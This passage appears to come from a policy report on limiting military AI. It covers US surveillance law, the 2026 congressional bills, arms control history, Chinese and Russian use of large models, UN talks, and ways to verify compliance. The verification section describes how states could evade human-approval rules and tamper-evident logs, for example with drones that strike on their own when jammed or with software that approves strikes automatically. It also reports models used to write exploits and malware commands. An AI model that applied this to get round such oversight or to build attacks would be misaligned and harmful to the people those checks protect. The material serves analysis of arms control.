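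Legal limits on the government's access to personal data may not apply when military agencies buy the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers. The National Security Agency later confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it mostly does not cover the apps from which brokers collect much of their data.

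This gap matters more with large models, because they could cheaply do the profiling Amodei warns about, which once took teams of analysts. The law would treat each purchase much as before, but the result would be far more intrusive.

Trump's memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but does not restrict lawful purchases of personal data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. The executive could restrict these purchases by changing its own procedures, but only Congress could make the restriction binding on the next president. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

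### What Congress has done, and the bills of 2026

So far Congress has mostly asked for information, and none of the provisions described here forbids an autonomous weapon. The defence act for 2024 required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 required regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and declared that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear decisions. This declaration is weaker than the ban in Biden's guidance, but it stayed in place after the change of president. The act for 2026 set up a team to assess AI models and a committee to study more advanced AI.

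Several members of Congress tried to go further after the dispute with Anthropic. On March 17, 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). The bill had made no progress of its own by May.

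Its limit on weapons is looser than that summary suggests. The bill forbids autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, which is the directive's vaguest phrase. It also allows a waiver if the secretary of defense grants it personally and in writing, according to the unofficial summary at congress.wiki (2026). Congress would receive notices, with classified annexes where necessary. The bill would still be an improvement on a Pentagon rule, because a later secretary could not simply delete a law.

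On June 2 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), the act would ban mass domestic surveillance, the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons, and the use of AI to target or launch nuclear weapons. The word "offensive" leaves room for missile defence. Gillibrand planned to offer parts of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

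The annual defense bill is the most likely route for such limits because Congress treats it as essential and passes it every year. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin said that limits had entered the Senate committee's base text, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties. The committee then approved a draft with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft otherwise largely supports wider use of generative AI and agents, and it includes a bipartisan proposal to study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. The House committee's version, approved on June 5, is sparser and would require the Pentagon to update its own directive. As of early October, Congress had not agreed on a final text.

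### Whether a statute binds where a contract does not

A statute avoids the main weakness of a usage policy because it applies to every supplier, and even to an open-weight model that the Pentagon runs on its own. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board also could not waive it.

But the history of surveillance law gives reasons for caution. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required. The public learned of this only in December 2005, when the New York Times reported it. The act had failed to prevent the wiretaps, and in 2007 and 2008 Congress changed it to allow much of the programme.

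Law can have some effect on a government even when outsiders don't know what it is doing, partly because some officials care about obeying the law. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign because they thought part of President Bush's secret surveillance programme was illegal, and Bush altered it. Few officials would resign over a breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

Courts are a weaker check than one might expect. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the revised surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications, information the government kept secret. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a suit by the owners of a Sudanese factory that US missiles had destroyed, because it considered the decision to strike a political question. A family in Minab would probably also fail under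 a new AI statute unless Congress expressly let them sue, and they might fail even then.

Congress therefore depends heavily on its own auditors. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a Government Accountability Office survey, published on October 14, of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

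The survey covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. The principles are also only a memo, so the survey cannot show how officials would treat a statute. But a statute would also need people to apply it, and the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Other democracies

European law leaves military AI almost entirely to national governments. The EU's treaties reserve national security for member states. The EU AI Act, the most detailed AI statute in any large democracy, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells a targeting model only to armies has no duties under it. If a military system is later put to civilian use, the act applies to that use.

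Britain relies on policy. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules on what it calls dependable AI. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers must take responsibility for AI in each part of the ministry. The rules bind staff more firmly than the American memo does, but ministers can change them without a vote in Parliament. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it also has a treaty duty to review new weapons.

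France's refusal of autonomous weapons sounds firmer, but it would not cover many weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. In 2019 the French defence minister said that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee defined the rejected weapons narrowly, as ones that can change their own operating rules and act without any assessment by commanders. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, under conditions.

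The American bills would therefore give limits on military AI a firmer legal basis than British or French policy does, if Congress passed them.

### The argument over detailed limits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argues that Congress has left the matter to companies, so people's privacy depends on what a few executives and officials agree to. The events of 2026 support this argument, since Anthropic lost its contracts for insisting on a surveillance limit, OpenAI obtained a similar limit within days, and Congress did not vote on either outcome.

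The main case against detailed limits is that legislators would get the details wrong. The right amount of human control differs between a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a crowded town, and the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had kept its standard flexible for this reason. A published rule could also help an enemy. If American drones had to wait for an operator's approval to attack, an enemy could stop them by jamming the radio link. One of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons is that they can work without such a link.

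These objections are strong against a single rule for every weapon, but much weaker against a ban on autonomous weapons in domestic policing or a warrant requirement for purchased data. Congress can also revise a statute in each year's defence bill, so it does not have to last for decades unchanged.

Vague limits are also risky because lawyers can read them narrowly. In 2002 government lawyers secretly interpreted the federal ban on torture as permitting waterboarding. Congress responded in 2015 by restricting interrogators to the methods in a published army manual, which left much less to interpret. A ban on killing without "appropriate" human judgment would leave government lawyers plenty of room for interpretation.

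Congress will soon have a chance to bargain with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to seek legislation for it (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president could create the command alone. But its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may require a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Legislators could demand limits on the weapons in return for those powers. However, the Senate committee's draft would already authorise a similar command, which weakens their bargaining position.

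## Do rivals hold back when democracies do?

A limit that Congress writes into law binds only American forces. Opponents say that China and Russia would take advantage of it. Supporters hope that rivals would follow, or that restraint at home would make an agreement easier to reach. Nobody can test either view on large models yet, because no major power has publicly stopped using them for an important military purpose. The closest evidence comes from earlier weapons, and it is mixed.

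### Four earlier weapons

| Who held back | Did rivals follow? | How could others check? | How useful was the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme | No inspections, only complaints to the UN Security Council | Limited for a nuclear power |
| States banned blinding lasers in 1995 | Yes | No inspections | Some, but legal lasers that dazzle for a moment do a similar job |
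| 122 states signed a ban on antipersonnel landmines in 1997 | Russia, China and the United States never joined, and five neighbours of Russia announced their withdrawal in 2025 | Members report on destroying their stocks | High for defending a long land border |
| The Soviet Union, France and the United States paused nuclear tests in 1991 and 1992 | China stopped in 1996 | Seismic stations pick up underground explosions | Modest for states that had already tested many times |

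President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

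This is probably the best example for people who think restraint just gives a rival an opening. But the United States may not have lost anything, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The lack of inspectors also made honest restraint as hard to see as cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were still making such weapons until he toured their old sites in 1991.

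The ban on blinding lasers has held much better. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, and states agreed on it before any army had fielded one. China had shown a portable laser of this kind at an arms fair in 1995 and reportedly stopped making it some years later. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. It attributes this success partly to how little the ban restricts armies, which may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

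The landmine treaty required more of its members, who have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, by Scharre and Lamberth's count in 2022. The United States did not join, but over time it stopped deploying mines and cut its stocks, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia did not stop, and its forces used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty. All five border Russia, and they had given up a weapon that their most likely enemy had kept. Most other members stayed in, but few of them expect a Russian invasion.

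Nuclear testing is the closest example of what supporters of restraint hope for. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991, and France and the United States paused in 1992. China continued, and France resumed for a few months from 1995, but both had stopped by the time states completed a treaty in 1996 that banned all tests. The treaty has never entered into force, so the restraint has depended mainly on each state seeing the others keep to it. In October 2025 President Trump called for new American tests, saying that other countries were testing, which suggests that such restraint could end quickly once a leader believes rivals have abandoned it.

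### What made restraint last

Scharre and Lamberth sort the conditions for successfully limiting a weapon into two groups. The first group concerns how much states want a limit, which depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. Military value usually matters more. States have mostly kept poison gas off the battlefield but have not given up nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because no other weapon can do the same job.

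The other group concerns whether a limit can work in practice. States need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, and they must be able to keep to it during a war. They also need a way to check whether others comply. It helps if only a few states have to agree.

A lack of clear lines explains many of the failures. Before the Second World War, states tried to restrict which ships submarines could attack and which places aircraft could bomb. Navies found the submarine rules unworkable, partly because an unarmed merchant ship could radio a submarine's position to enemy warships. Full bans have generally done better than rules on how to use a weapon. The large nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules and still worked for years, but they involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

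Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference to whether states kept it. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War and kept informal understandings in the Cold War, such as the American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons. Fear of retaliation restrained them more than fear of a court. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on how AI developers can make claims that others can check, similarly notes that no outside authority enforces arms control, so states rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity is harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology, or when one defection gives the others a reason to defect.

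One country's restraint can last a long time if nobody threatens that country. Japan's rulers let firearms production dwindle from the early 1600s and kept the country largely without modern guns for some 250 years. The policy lasted until 1853, when an American fleet arrived with cannon that fired 64-pound shot. Japan's coastal guns were more than 200 years old and fired six- to eight-pound shot. The United States has plenty of rivals, so unilateral restraint on a decisive weapon would be much riskier for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a use that adds little to military strength.

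These cases have limits as evidence. Scharre and Lamberth class the biological weapons ban as "generally successful, with some exceptions". That is generous, because one exception was a secret Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people. States also choose which weapons to negotiate about, so the record probably contains more easy cases than a random sample of weapons would.

### Which conditions large models meet

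Large models meet few of these conditions as a group. "No AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas", and Scharre and Lamberth compare it to states renouncing industrialisation in the late 19th century. Yet states did manage to ban some products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets, without giving up chemistry. The prospects therefore depend on the particular use:

| Condition | Target lists and analysis | Autonomous weapons | Decision to launch nuclear weapons |
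|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No | No | Probably |
| Widely felt horror | Weak | Strong if they target people | Strong |
| Clear line | No | Disputed | Fairly clear |
| Few states needed | No | No | Yes, nine |
| Others can check | No | Rarely | No |

The case for limiting AI-generated target lists is weak because they cause no new kind of injury, any army with an open-weight model could make them, and nobody could say exactly when a helpful summary becomes a target list.

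The prospects for mutual restraint look far better with nuclear weapons. A leader who hands a launch decision to a model gains little and risks a catastrophic mistake. The one reason a state might still want automation is the fear that a first strike would kill everyone able to order a reply. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to guard against this, but it left the final decision to people in a bunker.

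A ban is also easier before armed forces depend on a weapon and officers build careers around it. States banned blinding lasers at that stage. That stage has passed for Maven and its competitors and is passing for autonomous weapons.

### What China and Russia do now

Analysts outside China, including those at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rely heavily on purchasing notices, research papers and arms fairs. These sources leave little doubt that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is interested in large models.

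In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built by fine-tuning an early version of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used Llama even though Meta's licence forbade military use. Chinese developers have since produced strong open-weight models of their own, so the PLA no longer needs an American one. Its purchasing notices from 2025 include requests for tools built on DeepSeek, and a few mention Alibaba's Qwen. An American official claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in PLA purchasing records.

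Some claims are more ambitious. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks on its own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claimed speed doesn't establish whether a commander should trust the assessments.

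A purchasing notice shows that somebody wanted a product, but the supplier may never have delivered it, or the staff may have soon stopped using it. A notice that mentions DeepSeek could be for a drone or for a system that drafts letters, and suppliers have a reason to add a fashionable name to a bid. The records can also understate use, because the most sensitive contracts are secret and an officer who downloads an open-weight model leaves no purchasing record. None of this evidence shows whether a Chinese officer must approve each target, which a treaty would most need to establish.

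Less is public about Russia's use of large models. Ukrainian officials have found Russian drones with onboard computers that can recognise targets, but that kind of image recognition doesn't require a large model. A better example is malicious software that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025. It sent requests in plain English to Qwen, a Chinese civilian model, and received commands to run on the victim's computer. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The Russian military had apparently used the Chinese model without any agreement between the two countries' armies.

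The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in February 2026 that "Russia and China are moving very fast" (Waldersee 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). He is probably right that both are advancing, but the public record is too thin to show how fast. Americans know about Maven's faults from courts, auditors and leaks, but most of what they know about the PLA's systems comes from advertisements and academic papers, which makes the Chinese systems easy to overrate.

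The record also doesn't show whether American restraint affects China. Google's departure from Maven and Anthropic's refusal gave China nothing to reciprocate, because the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Only restraint by the US government would test whether China responds, and the clearest example of that so far concerns nuclear weapons.

### Declarations on nuclear weapons and military AI

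In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The short statement had no definitions and no means of checking compliance, but it mattered because both governments publicly accepted the same rule. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia had not joined them.

The rule has gained little support since. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The votes suggest that a promise between two leaders is easier to get than a commitment to everyone else. They don't prove that any government wants a model to launch missiles, because nuclear powers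 dislike any outside rule about their arsenals. The American promise also lost some domestic support when Trump dropped Biden's matching rule for agencies.

Broader declarations have lost support as well. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain", known as REAIM:

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
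| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, 45 later | No | No |

The 2026 text is undemanding. It lists 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. States would share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception that covers almost anything a defence ministry wants to keep secret. The text doesn't mention human control over nuclear weapons, although an expert commission linked to the summits had recommended a binding agreement on it.

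Of the 85 states that attended, only 35 signed on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, among them Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan. Brekelmans described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves when their adversaries don't. This dilemma was probably one reason so few signed. Several delegates told Waldersee that quarrels between the United States and Europe had also made governments wary of signing any joint text. An adviser to the process added that some states disliked the move towards more concrete policies. The low number is therefore weak evidence of how states feel about military AI in particular.

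### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The most ambitious negotiations concern autonomous weapons. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. All 128 members have to agree to any new protocol, so a single government can block it.

The members began a review conference in Geneva on November 16, 2026. An expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. Diplomats told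 reporters that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend its legal form. The group's instructions use the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

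Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, the members have agreed to produce a text, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028, when they will have more autonomous weapons to protect.

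The number of states that support a treaty varies widely with the question they are asked. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that calls for negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters of a binding agreement. About 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, and at least 50 asked for a strict timetable. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. Ukraine's position is notable because it depends on drones to survive, although it gives up nothing by backing a treaty that Russia is blocking.

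China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few weapons anyone is building. A treaty that used this definition could be widely signed and still have almost no effect.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the UN process, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Only 14 states backed a full mine ban at the convention's 1995 conference, but 122 signed one two years later. A treaty on autonomous weapons would start with far more support. It could discourage arms makers in member states and perhaps embarrass some governments that stayed out, as the mine ban embarrassed the US government. But the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons are among those that matter most, probably wouldn't join. If Russia kept its autonomous drones, Poland and the Baltic states would face the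 same problem they had with mines.

Scharre and Lamberth's history gives some reason to think that both sides in Geneva argue too much about legal form. A non-binding rule with a clear limit and some way to check compliance might restrain states more than a treaty on "meaningful human control" that each government interprets for itself. The American proposal had the weaker legal form, but that alone wouldn't give it a clear limit.

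### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have made more progress on talking about AI than on limiting it. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

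The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". Comparing methods is sensible, but it doesn't commit either country to use them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

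When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected.

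Xi risks little by talking about limits, since he hasn't offered to open any Chinese system to inspection. Still, he keeps raising the subject while the American president rejects global rules, so it is hard to argue that China refuses even to discuss limits. The better argument for caution is that the United States would have trouble telling whether China kept a promise.

### Why compliance is hard to check

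Suppose two states agree that a person must approve every drone attack. An inspector visits a base and watches on an operator's screen as a drone finds a truck and waits for approval, so it appears to comply. After the inspector leaves, an engineer changes one setting so that the drone attacks without waiting, and sends the change to 5,000 drones that night. The airframe, camera, chip and AI model are unchanged.

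The state could also cheat more subtly, with software that waits for approval while the radio link works and attacks on its own when an enemy jams the link. This is a plausible military feature, and the inspector would miss it unless he tested the drone under jamming.

Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state can update software much faster than it can build missiles or nuclear enrichment plants. An inspector's count of missile silos will probably still be roughly right a month later, but what the inspector learned about a drone's software may be largely out of date by then.

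Even when a war can be observed, public information often can't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A strike looks much the same on video whether an officer studied the target for an hour, pressed a button without looking, or played no part.

The use of decision-support systems is even harder to detect, because they leave no distinctive object behind. An observer can't tell from a missile whether Claude, DeepSeek or a human officer proposed its target.

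States also have legitimate reasons to resist inspection. Someone who sees a drone's software could learn how to fool it. A similar worry shaped the 1971 treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed. The Soviet Union wanted all seabed installations open to inspection, but the United States refused because inspectors could have visited its other military sites there. The two sides settled for observing from outside, which was enough because a nuclear installation on the seabed would be large and hard to hide.

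### Proposed remedies

Several researchers propose counting chips, because training a large model takes many of them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text (C ≈ 6ND). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 17 days. If a state declares its chips and how it used them, an inspector can calculate the largest training run they could have carried out and look for chip time that the declared uses don't explain.

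*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for limits on dangerous models, because there is no agreed way yet to define which models are dangerous. That would suit an agreement on the pace of AI development, but it suits military limits badly because military uses can require so little computation. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million fragments of military text needs only about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight of those chips could complete in roughly five hours. Running the finished model to rank targets might take even fewer, and no plausible accounting system would detect computation on this scale.

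Counting chips also depends on knowing where they are. Inspectors have to check both that a declaration is correct and that it is complete, a distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes partly from nuclear safeguards. Completeness is harder to check, and one undeclared data centre makes the rest of the accounts misleading. Chips are easier to trace for now because production is concentrated among a few companies. Export controls may preserve that concentration, or they may push China to make more of its own chips, as Scharre and Lamberth warned. Outsiders would find those chips harder to trace.

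Inspections have a longer record, but mostly for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in over 50 years, and only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War. The chemical weapons treaty lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but as of 2021 no member had done so. The threat of inspection may have been enough to deter violations, or governments may have thought an accusation would do them too much harm, which would make the right to inspect less useful.

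Inspectors of military AI would need a way to keep the software from being changed. They might monitor it continuously, or engineers might build the approval step into hardware, so that a drone's fuse physically can't arm without an operator's coded signal. The hardware approach would slow cheating, since a state would have to rebuild each weapon. Armed forces will resist it, though, because an enemy could jam the signal.

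Tamper-proof logs would record what a system recommended, who approved it and when. Each entry can include a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone later deletes or alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The state could give an inspector only the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the operation, and open the entries if a dispute arose over a strike like the one at Minab.

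A log of this kind can show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the record was true or complete. A state could run some drones without logging, or have a program press the approval button. But the log would show if an operator approved 200 targets at three-second intervals. Logs are therefore more promising for exposing careless approval by a mostly cooperative government than for catching one determined to cheat. A democracy's own courts and auditors could also use them without a rival's consent.

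Incident channels address a different danger, that of misunderstanding. They can help prevent it, but they don't check compliance with any agreement. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack. A phone line would let Washington explain, and the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls the idea "a step in the right direction". But China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the phone, as the investor Stephen Wu told AFP.

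### Limits that states could check today

Limits are easiest to check when they cover things outsiders can see. States could agree on how unmanned warships must behave near other ships, such as how close they may come and how they must signal before using force. Any captain nearby could observe a breach. A state could still change the software overnight, but captains would see the effect at the next encounter.

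States could also limit a weapon's size, range or payload instead of its software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whether a person controls them or not. A captured drone would then be enough to prove a violation. But the ban would cover some of the most useful weapons of the war in Ukraine, and a state could hide thousands of them in a workshop. A limit on large armed aircraft or ships that can operate without a crew would be easier to check and to accept.

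Outsiders can already partly check large data centres. Satellite images show the buildings and their power supply, and chip sales give a rough idea of what is inside. These checks might support a declaration of total computing capacity, confirmed by inspections, but they couldn't establish which models an army uses or what for.

No outsider can currently check whether a person approves every strike, whether an army uses a large model to rank targets, or whether a nuclear command keeps people in charge. A state could gain a real military advantage by cheating on either of the first two, so promises about them are fragile without checks. The nuclear promise is more likely to hold, because a state that secretly let a model decide on a launch would mainly endanger itself. It has reason to keep the promise even if it believes its rival won't.

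## What is gained by deploying first?

A state is most tempted to break a limit when it expects to gain by getting ahead. Hegseth assumed it would gain when he wrote in January that "speed wins". If he is right, even a government that would prefer mutual restraint has to hurry. But if a lead brings little advantage or lasts only a few months, armed forces can do more testing and accept stricter limits than his slogan implies.

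### When one state's safety threatens another

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma. Between the world wars, for example, Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy strong enough to do that could also raid coasts and cut countries off from their colonies, so it threatened Japan whatever the British intended.

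Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land or to hold one's own. The other is whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A fortress cannot invade anybody, but a tank can guard a border or cross it. Together these give four situations:

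| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive forces look alike | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | A dilemma remains, but states can feel safe with moderate forces |
| They look different | No dilemma, but aggression can pay; others get some warning | Safest |

Missile submarines were his main example of defensive forces that look different from offensive ones. In the 1970s their missiles could destroy cities in retaliation, but finding and sinking the other side's submarines took separate equipment. Each superpower could therefore build more missile submarines without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Amodei worries that a very capable AI might find hidden submarines, which would be a move from the safest situation to one in which attack has the advantage.

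Large models are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it. Software that plans a counterattack can also plan a surprise attack. A rival can see that an army has bought such a system, but not how the army intends to use it.

The evidence on whether AI favours attack is mixed, and much of it comes from drones that do not use large models. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that drones seem to be making the front lines in Ukraine more static, because they spot troops who gather for an assault. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. The boats helped a country defending itself, but an attacker could use them too.

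Speed matters more in cyber operations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers gain from every day a fix is delayed. Defenders also have a reason to use AI quickly, because they can respond by shipping fixes sooner, and this use doesn't threaten anyone.

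Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Before 1914, European governments thought that attack had a large advantage, so each hurried to mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thinks that governments would have had no reason to rush if they had understood this. A government that wrongly believes AI gives an advantage to whoever moves first could create the same kind of crisis.

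### Two games

Suppose that two states, A and B, can each deploy AI for a military use or hold back. Jervis compares two games they might be playing. In the tables below, each pair shows A's ranking of the outcome and then B's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

In a prisoner's dilemma the rankings are:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A deploys | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

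Whatever B does, A does better by deploying, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and end up with their third choice, although both would have preferred that neither deploy. A promise from B to hold back doesn't help, because A would take advantage of it by deploying.

In a stag hunt they are:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

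The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off after a rabbit. In this game, A wants to hold back if B does. A deploys only if it fears that B will, so reassurance can persuade it to hold back.

The worse A would suffer if B cheated, the more reassurance it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that A values the four outcomes, from best to worst, at 4, 3, 2 and 0, and thinks that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p to A, and deploying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A should hold back if p is at least two thirds. If being cheated is less damaging, say worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one half. Jervis makes the same point about real states, arguing that one that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does.

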